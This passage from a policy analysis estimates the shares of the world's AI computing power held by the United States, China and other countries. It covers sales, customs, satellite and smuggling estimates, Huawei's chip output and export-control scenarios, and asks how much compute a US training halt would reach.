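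The owners dataset, which Epoch AI launched in April 2026, divides the chips among companies. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits this half between the five hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with the companies' investment spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13%, because at a constant 11% Meta would have been spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia's chips during an AI building boom. Epoch AI counts Google and Amazon as the owners of the chips they design, and all of Huawei's chips as Chinese.

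The dataset has a category for companies based in mainland China but none for American companies as a group. To estimate the American share, an analyst has to add up the American companies and then decide how much of a large remainder, called "Other", to count as American. "Other" includes CoreWeave, an American cloud company with 850 megawatts of active data centres. It also includes many projects supported by governments outside the United States. Such projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. The American share is therefore higher than the total for the separately listed American companies, but lower than that total plus all of "Other".

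The Chinese category understates the compute that Chinese developers can use. It leaves out smuggled chips unless the reader turns on a separate estimate, and the dataset assigns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to their owners. The dataset also doesn't record where any of the chips are, so it can't show how much American-owned compute is outside the United States.

Sales figures also count chips before they are in operation, and the gap is wider because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer. This overstates the shares of countries that are buying fastest. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired, which overstates the shares of countries that bought early, though less so while most of the stock is new.

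A third dataset estimates how much computing power AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose how many chips are available to them, so the researchers often have to infer the number from power capacity and spending on compute. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the least certain because their parent companies also use their chips for advertising, search and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The dataset so far covers only five developers, all American, so researchers cannot calculate national shares of use from it.

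### Customs records

Customs data are the best basis for a location share because they record where goods go. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a chip imports explorer, launched in October 2026, that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The analysis relies on companies packaging nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). (Packaging joins the processor to its memory and prepares it for mounting on a board.) Almost every such chip in use elsewhere must therefore have left Taiwan at some point, probably with a customs declaration. Chips that China makes for itself never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds them from production data.

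Ordinary trade statistics are a poor way to estimate national shares of AI compute. The think tank AEI points out that American imports of chips from Taiwan and South Korea look surprisingly small. Many chips go first to a third country for packaging, or arrive in the United States inside finished devices, which customs officers count as phones and computers. The product codes also cover all chips, computers and parts, so they can't isolate AI chips, according to World Trade Atlas, a website built on a common international trade database. That database groups Taiwan's exports with those of other places under "Other Asia". An analyst tracing AI chips has to follow servers as well as loose chips, and subtract whatever an assembling country re-exports.

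Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who used only Malaysia's records would count most of those servers as still in Malaysia. When neither country records a shipment, analysts attribute the chips to the last country that declared them and underestimate China's share.

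Estimates also depend heavily on how chips are converted into computing power. China reportedly has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, because more of its chips are slower models. A mistake about which models a country imported can therefore matter as much as a mistake about how many it imported. The explorer covers chips acquired since 2022 and shows where they arrived, but not who owns or rents them.

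### Satellite images and power

Analysts can estimate the compute of a single data centre from outside. Satellite images show buildings, electrical equipment and cooling units, and nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling limits how many of them can run. Pilz and his colleagues relate chips to power with a formula that, for 2025, comes to

power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 2.03 × 1.10.

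The factor of 2.03 covers processors, switches and storage in the same system, and 1.10 covers cooling and other losses in the building. Multiplying the chips' rated power by both factors gives about 310 megawatts for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has 200,000 chips rated at 700 watts each. For machines whose owners had reported their power needs, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the reported figures.

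An analyst who has worked out a site's power can use the same formula to calculate the number of chips, but must first assume which chips the site uses. Computing speed per watt has risen by about 34% a year in the leading machines, so assuming chips two years newer than the real ones makes the estimate of compute 1.8 times the true figure. Analysts can easily overestimate compute at a Chinese site full of less efficient domestic chips, and can also do so at a new building, where the cooling may be in place months before the servers arrive.

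Epoch AI has used this method where it lacked sales data. Amazon had not said how many Trainium2 chips it had made, but satellite images and company statements suggested that two sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about 1.3 million by January 2026. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of the total this was. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had grown by 150% in the quarter when the sites came into use. If all of that growth came from the new sites, they held 60% of the rented chips (1.5/2.5). Allowing for Amazon's own use, Epoch AI assumed the two sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips and estimated a total of 2 to 3 million. Amazon has since disclosed its volumes, and Epoch AI now relies mainly on those figures.

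The method can't yet produce national shares, because Epoch AI's collection of data centres favours the largest sites and still covers a minority of the world's AI compute. It is useful in a national comparison for checking other figures one site at a time, including in China, where Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre.

### Training compute by country

Another method is to add up the training compute of each country's published models. This counts compute by the developer's nationality, wherever the chips were. The totals show which countries have carried out large training runs, but not how much compute each country has.

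Adding up the training compute of published models leaves out failed runs, experiments, unpublished models and the chips that serve users. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so a lot of capacity never appears in the figures for finished models. Recent releases also dominate the total. If training compute grows fourfold every year, the past twelve months account for about three quarters of all the compute ever used for training, so one secret run can change a country's share a great deal. Countries look larger if their developers publish their methods, and smaller than their capabilities would suggest if their developers distil other models or use better algorithms.

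### Government totals

Official totals are hard to compare between countries. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, and give a speed without stating the numerical precision. A claim of 10^18 operations per second could describe 500 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic, 1,000 using 16-bit, or roughly 15,000 using 32-bit. Some announcements give one figure for a whole computing zone with several data centres, and an analyst may count the same chips again when adding up individual sites. Others give the number of server racks, which can hold very different numbers of chips.

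Official Chinese data have also become less complete. Chinese announcements of new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. The remaining totals could overstate or understate China's AI compute, depending on which of these problems is largest. Comparing one of these totals with an American figure in H100-equivalents produces a ratio with no clear meaning.

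### Matching the estimate to the order

For a halt that applied only on American soil, the right figure is the share of AI compute located in the United States, as estimated from customs records. Analysts can use lists of clusters to check that share and identify the large sites it includes.

The share of AI compute that American companies own is the relevant figure for an order that applies to them wherever they operate. But ownership is only a starting point for working out what a government could enforce. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where they produce. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one involves work in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. According to the report, neither a headquarters nor production in a country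 is enough to establish that its government has control.

Estimating how much frontier development a national halt would stop at once requires knowing how much compute developers use. The users dataset gives this figure for the five large American developers. It would need to cover Chinese and European developers on the same basis to show how much development would continue elsewhere.

To estimate China's ability to carry on during a halt, an analyst has to add up all the compute its developers could use, from every source, without counting any chips twice. Planned sites belong in a separate forecast, which matters more the longer the halt lasts. If the halt depended on other countries' compliance, satellite images could help inspectors find large sites and track their growth, but would not show whether the chips inside were training a new model or serving an old one.

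## How the shares moved from 2023 to 2026

The world's AI compute has grown so quickly that chips bought before 2024 hardly affect today's national shares. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The amount of compute added each quarter grew fastest in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, at a rate of roughly sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since then, or this may be a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

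These rates imply that cumulative sales were roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 7 million at the end of 2024, then tripled to about 20 million by the end of 2025. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers acquired another 13 million in the first half of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, bringing the total to about 33 million. Purchases from before 2024 would then be only 6% of that.

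### Shares by location

| What the figure covers | Date or period | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Compute acquired in six months | first half of 2026 | 78% | 22% together with everyone else | |

The top row comes from Epoch AI's list of clusters. Germany, Japan and France have only marginal shares in that list, although they have long been strong in conventional supercomputing. The other two rows are based on customs records and Chinese production data. Epoch AI published the figures for the whole period since 2022, and 何 reports the figure for early 2026.

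The American shares of 75% in May 2025 and 72% in October 2026 don't show a decline, because one comes from a partial list of clusters and the other from a count of all the chips acquired over several years. 何 also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of frontier computing capacity at the end of 2025, which can't be added to either series without knowing whether it refers to location or ownership. RAND's figures of 77% and 12% come from another count.

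Only the two customs figures can show a trend. The American share of compute acquired in early 2026 was higher than its average since 2022, so the earlier average must have been lower than 72%. If the cumulative figure runs to the middle of 2026, the first half of that year accounts for about 39% of the total, and

72% = 0.39 × 78% + 0.61 × average share from 2022 to 2025.

The average US share of new compute for 2022 to 2025 is then about 68%. If 30% of the total was bought in the first half of 2026, rather than the estimated 39%, the average would rise only to 69%. But these figures don't show the share for each year. The United States might have acquired 68% of new compute every year, or 60% until the end of 2024 and 72% in 2025.

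American hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and official sales of Nvidia chips to China paused in 2025 after Washington tightened the controls on the H20. Both probably helped raise the American share. If the United States kept taking 78% of new compute and purchases kept growing at the same rate, its cumulative share would reach about 76% by the middle of 2027.

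The largest sites are even more concentrated. The capacity of the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and every record holder on Epoch AI's list is American. The first is a Google site at Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 the largest was the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, with 300,000. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. To match the largest American sites during an American halt, a Chinese developer would have to build much bigger data centres or connect many smaller ones.

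### Why China's share can be 5%, 10%, 15% or 18%

The 18% is a share of the number of chips, not of their computing power. Together with the 10% figure, it implies that the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

The 15% and 10% figures both measure computing power located in China, but they come from different samples. The gaps in the cluster list could have made the 15% figure too high or too low. China's share may have fallen after May 2025 as American purchases grew, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the fall.

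The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that mainland Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The estimate counts chips that Chinese customers bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but leaves out smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Five per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is about one million. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000, which would raise the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%. The estimate's full range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, would put the share between about 7% and 13%. Cambricon's chips would add a little more. The two figures are therefore consistent, but the range for smuggling is so wide that they were unlikely to conflict.

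None of the four figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware that entered China. The 10% figure is the most useful of the four for a halt that China did not join, because it covers Chinese-made chips and at least some of the smuggled ones. Chinese developers could use more than that as long as they could keep renting chips abroad.

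### Ownership by the hyperscalers

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Some of this rise may come from gaps in the data, which include Google's own chips only from 2023 onward. Any missing older chips would have made the hyperscalers' share look too small at first.

Total compute grew about eightfold between those two quarters. For the five companies' share to rise from 63% to 71% over that time, they must have bought about 72% of the compute added. By the end, their share of the total was almost equal to their share of new purchases, so it will rise much further only if they buy a larger share of new chips.

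Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and nearly 4 million of these were in chips of its own design. Production of those chips has since grown, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

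American companies' combined share is between 74% and 95%. The minimum is the hyperscalers' 71% plus xAI's two Colossus data centres. The share would reach the maximum only if every owner outside China were American, which is not the case because other countries have many government-backed projects.

This concentration would make an American halt easier to enforce. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. A government order to half a dozen data-centre owners could cut off most of the compute used by the leading American developers, even if a developer tried to evade an order addressed to it.

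### Use, and a halt that leaves services running

OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 at the end of 2023. Its use grew from around 5% of cumulative chip sales to between 8% and 9%. Many of the chips sold were not yet running, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

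Anthropic probably used more than 1 million H100-equivalents at that time, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with OpenAI, they accounted for 20% to 30% of operating compute. Cloud companies used up to another 5% to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The labs inside Google and Meta may together have used about 15%, assuming each gets roughly half of its parent company's chips. These shares add up to 35% to 50%, which is why Epoch AI estimates the total at less than half.

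All of these figures combine research and training with inference, which means running finished models for users. A halt that stopped training but allowed commercial services would therefore affect less compute than these totals. Suppose the five largest American developers use 45% of the world's compute and devote half of that share to research and training. The halt would stop them from advancing the frontier, but it would free only about 22% of the world's compute, most of which they could use to serve more customers. Nearly four fifths of the world's AI chips would carry on with the same work as before.

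If services were allowed to continue, the companies could also keep earning money and buying chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI recently estimated that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the developers' compute grew at that pace during a two-year halt, they would have nearly seven times as much by the end and could make up part of the lost time. Growth might well be slower, since customers could leave for better foreign models and investors might not pay for so many chips without new models to train. A government worried about a burst of progress after the halt could limit chip purchases as well as training.

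Enforcement would be harder than under a complete shutdown, because companies can use the same chips for either purpose. The company using a data centre can also change quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

The share of the world's compute that a training halt could affect is probably growing. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled, their combined share would double in about two and a half years. Epoch AI presents this as a simple illustration rather than a forecast.

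### American capacity abroad and the planned Gulf sites

About 18% of the compute acquired since 2022 is outside both the United States and China. Richardson and colleagues found that American operators accounted for about half the value of data centre projects abroad. If the same is true of AI chips, American companies own about half of that 18%, or roughly 9% of the world's compute. A halt that covered US territory and American-owned data centres abroad would then reach very roughly 81% of the world's compute, compared with 72% for US territory alone.

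Several very large projects could increase the share outside the United States. These were the main plans for the Gulf and the rest of Asia on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025:

| Site | Power | Planned for | Owner or builder | Expected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 2030 | G42 (Emirati), with American operators | American companies and G42 |
| Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | 2031 | DataVolt (Saudi) | not specified |
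| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 0.5 GW | 2030 | Humain (Saudi) | not specified |
| Southwest South Korea | 3 GW | 2028 | not specified | not specified |
| Jamnagar, India | 1 GW | 2027 | Reliance (Indian) | Reliance Jio and cloud customers |

The Abu Dhabi campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI. The list gives 2029 as its expected date and attributes it to OpenAI's Stargate project. Many of the dates are guesses, and some of these sites may never reach their full size.

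Together the five projects would draw 11 gigawatts, a large amount compared with the AI data centres operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts ran 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute then, so the world's total was about 13 to 19 gigawatts if OpenAI's chips were typically efficient. But most of the planned capacity would arrive around 2030, and OpenAI alone has forecast having more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

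Suppose that in 2030 all other AI data centres draw 100 gigawatts, with 75 of them in the United States, and that American companies own exactly those 75. If all five projects are complete and use equally efficient chips, the American share by location falls from 75% to 68%. What happens to the share by ownership depends on who buys the chips for the new sites:

- If American companies own only the one-gigawatt Stargate site, their share also falls to about 68%.
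- If they own the whole Abu Dhabi campus, it falls to 72%.
- If they own everything at all five sites, it rises to 77%.

The American share by ownership stays the same only if American companies own three quarters of the new capacity. The plans made in 2025 fell well short of that, since Saudi and Indian companies were to own several of the sites. Building in the Gulf therefore lowers the American share by ownership too, unless American cloud companies buy most of the chips. An order to American companies would also not stop work at a planned one-gigawatt campus in France, which has French and Emirati investment and where the French developer Mistral is listed as the user.

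American companies could still be the main users of the Gulf sites, and a US-only halt would apply to them there regardless of who owned the buildings. G42 could keep using its own part of the Abu Dhabi campus.

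## Where China gets its computing power

Chinese developers get AI compute by legally importing foreign chips, buying chips designed in China, using smuggled chips, and renting chips in other countries. An American halt would not by itself take away any of this compute. How much China lost would depend on what the US government did at the same time with export controls, which affect each source differently.

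### How much comes from each source

Most estimates are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of the smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, implies that legal imports and domestic chips together came to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents by then. Huawei's 2025 production accounts for 530,000 of that, and older Huawei chips and Cambricon's chips bring the domestic total to perhaps 640,000, which leaves about 500,000 for legal imports. Nvidia's H20 accounts for about 220,000 of the legal imports, and most of the rest are probably older chips that Nvidia also made for the Chinese market.

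Rented compute is much harder to estimate, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that large American cloud providers hold, allows for what American laboratories rent, and estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million. The upper figure would be nearly half of the world's compute, so it is better read as a limit than as a likely value. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, including rented chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Subtracting the other three sources from 2.8 million leaves about a million rented.

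| Source | Rough estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Range | Effect of a US halt with tight export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 500,000 | 400,000 to 700,000 | New deliveries stop, but chips in China keep running |
| Domestic chips | 640,000 | 550,000 to 750,000 | Production continues, with less foreign memory |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | New deliveries shrink, but chips in China keep running |
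| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | 670,000 to 9 million | Access could end within months |

Only the smuggling range, a 90% interval, comes from a full statistical model. The ranges for legal and domestic chips come from simple subtraction and would change a lot if the US Commerce Department's much lower count of Huawei chips were right.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The table supports this and suggests a higher share for the end of 2025. Smuggled and rented chips supply 46% of the total using the lowest figures for both, and 59% using the central figures. Huawei's production during 2026 has probably lowered the share. Roughly half of China's compute therefore came through channels that American enforcement could have narrowed. Rented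 compute is the most exposed because the chips are outside China and their owners can cut off a customer.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

A smuggler has to get a chip out of the legitimate supply chain and then sell it in China. Epoch AI estimates the volume at each stage and combines the results.

The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales up for smuggling that nobody noticed:

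smuggled chips = alleged chips that reached China ÷ fraction of smuggling detected.

Epoch AI's best guess is that investigators have detected about 25% of the smuggling, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived and made up 25% of the total, the total would be about 520,000, close to Epoch's median estimate of 530,000. The same 130,000 would put the total at 1.3 million if investigators had detected only 10% of the smuggling, and at about 160,000 if they had detected 80%.

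The second estimate starts with the grey market in China, where selling these chips is legal:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ fraction of chips sold through vendors.

For 2024, typical values from Epoch AI's ranges are 75 vendors, 1,600 chips per vendor and 82%. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives about 146,000 chips. The full calculation covers both years and has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on indictments, and gets 660,000.

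The blended range is narrower than either original range, and may be too narrow. Reporters saw servers on sale in China that may have come from the same scheme as those in the largest indictment, so a mistake about that scheme could affect both estimates. Two cases also account for about 90% of the alleged compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

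Earlier estimates are similar but provide little independent support. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also modelled its grey-market estimate on CNAS's work. Its total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent and powerful.

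Trade records provide a separate kind of evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz finds the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, so a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate would have passed through Malaysia alone. Part of the gap may have a legal explanation, since China may record ordinary servers from a Malaysian factory as Malaysian even if they arrive through a third country.

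In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis compare Taiwanese and Chinese records and find a far larger mismatch: China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Most of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records only its next stop. The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The analysts say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, which is above Epoch AI's median estimate but covers most of an additional year. They believe the largest source is re-export from the United States. If so, American customs officers could do a lot to reduce smuggling without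 help from allies.

Shipments traced individually through documents make up only a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. These records confirm the routes but are of little use for estimating the scale of the trade.

### Renting, and the November 2026 rule

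Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. In August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, an American agency began to map how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The export rule followed in November.

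Its threshold for renting to Chinese companies without a licence, about 760 H100s, applies to linked data centres as a group, Morrison Foerster notes, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer over several connected sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, contains several other changes:

- The new country licence, which does not apply to chips for American-owned companies, covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well as Malaysia.
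- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls. This makes it harder for Chinese companies to have AI chips made abroad through intermediaries.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls themselves.

The rule also formally repeals the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced.

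Officials will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule could end up nearly banning large-scale renting or only supervising it. The 90 days for data centres that already serve Chinese companies end on 17 February 2027. If they carry on without a licence, the stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which would hurt operators that want to expand more than those content with their present chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, but the same chips can train language models, so inspectors would have to check what a customer like ByteDance runs on them. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from home.

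Suppliers and lenders began to pull back at about the same time. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banking executives said lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. These steps reduce future renting and smuggling much more than they reduce the computing power Chinese developers already have.

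### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Chinese-made chips would be the hardest source for the United States to cut off. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% if all the uncertain figures are set in Huawei's favour. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as an H100.

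High-bandwidth memory currently limits the number of chips Huawei can make. The company seems to have designed its 2026 range around the shortage:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of a common type, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| HBM from a foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of the chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of it to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Tighter controls on memory would therefore slow Huawei sooner than controls on finished chips, if foreign memory manufacturers enforced them.

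Forecasts of faster growth usually start with processors, which are in better supply than the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they need. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year, but most would be of limited use without HBM. Chinese memory makers are expanding, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73:1 in 2026 to 11:1 in 2028. China's weaker processors would then become the main constraint, because SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs to make better ones.

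Huawei has already beaten some forecasts of its chip production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed Huawei would make 400,000 chips that year in its median case and 800,000 in a very aggressive one. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000. But even in the aggressive case, Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. If an American halt cut demand for Nvidia's chips, Huawei's share of the world's new computing power would rise even if its own production did not.

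Huawei has used these chips to build a data centre at Horinger, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. It grew from 19,000 in March 2026 to 41,000 in May, then doubled again by August, when another building opened. The next stage should bring it to 104,000 this month, but Epoch AI projects slower growth after that, to 141,000 by early 2028. The site's computing equipment needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.4 for a cluster of actual H100s, though China can supply the extra power more easily than the chips.

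### Can Chinese developers train on Chinese chips?

Until recently, Chinese developers rarely trained their models on Chinese chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that over 90% of 130 language models released by Chinese developers from 2017 to 2024 had used Western chips for training. Huawei's software was unreliable and poorly documented, so companies often kept their Nvidia chips for training and ran finished models on Huawei's.

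The best evidence of a change comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was technically plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The usual approximation is

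training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

Cunningham calculates that 50,000 chips of the type Meituan probably used could do this in about 33 days. That makes the claim plausible, although Meituan hasn't disclosed how much time it lost to failures. LongCat still performs well below the leading models.

DeepSeek is a more commonly cited but weaker example. According to a leaked transcript, its founder told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham finds that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later stages of training, in which a model mostly generates and scores answers. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek used them for the main training run of its V4 model. The four-to-one ratio is about right for running models, but in large training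 runs one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips.

A developer could still train a strong model at that exchange rate. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming it used as much training data as LongCat. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips could repeat the final run in about 49 days. The whole Horinger site has over three times the rated capacity of such a cluster. But the final run is often a fifth or less of a project's compute, so the developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for most of a year. Huawei will make around 320,000 this year, enough for a few such projects if nobody else gets many chips. That is unlikely while Chinese companies also need them to serve customers.

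DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes the documents. If tighter controls cut off new Nvidia chips during a halt, China could keep training models as large as its current ones. But it would have much less compute left for experiments, which developers need most to pass the old frontier.

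### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, forecasts the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, under two scenarios. In the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American hyperscalers. In the second, Washington enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H100 but with better memory. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

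| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

For every 100 units of compute the United States has in 2030, Chinese companies would have 6 if they had neither access to American chips nor success in domestic production, 20 if they had one of the two, and 33 if they had both. A strong expansion of Chinese chipmaking could therefore fully offset strict controls by 2030. It could not do so in 2027, because Chinese factories will not have had time to expand. A halt of one or two years that began soon would fall in the period when controls have the most effect.

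Rhodium Group thinks a muddled outcome between the two scenarios is most likely, since China may retaliate and Trump's advisers disagree. Its ratios are also based on the assumption that the United States keeps adding compute, which might not happen during a halt.

### Who would buy the chips that American developers no longer wanted?

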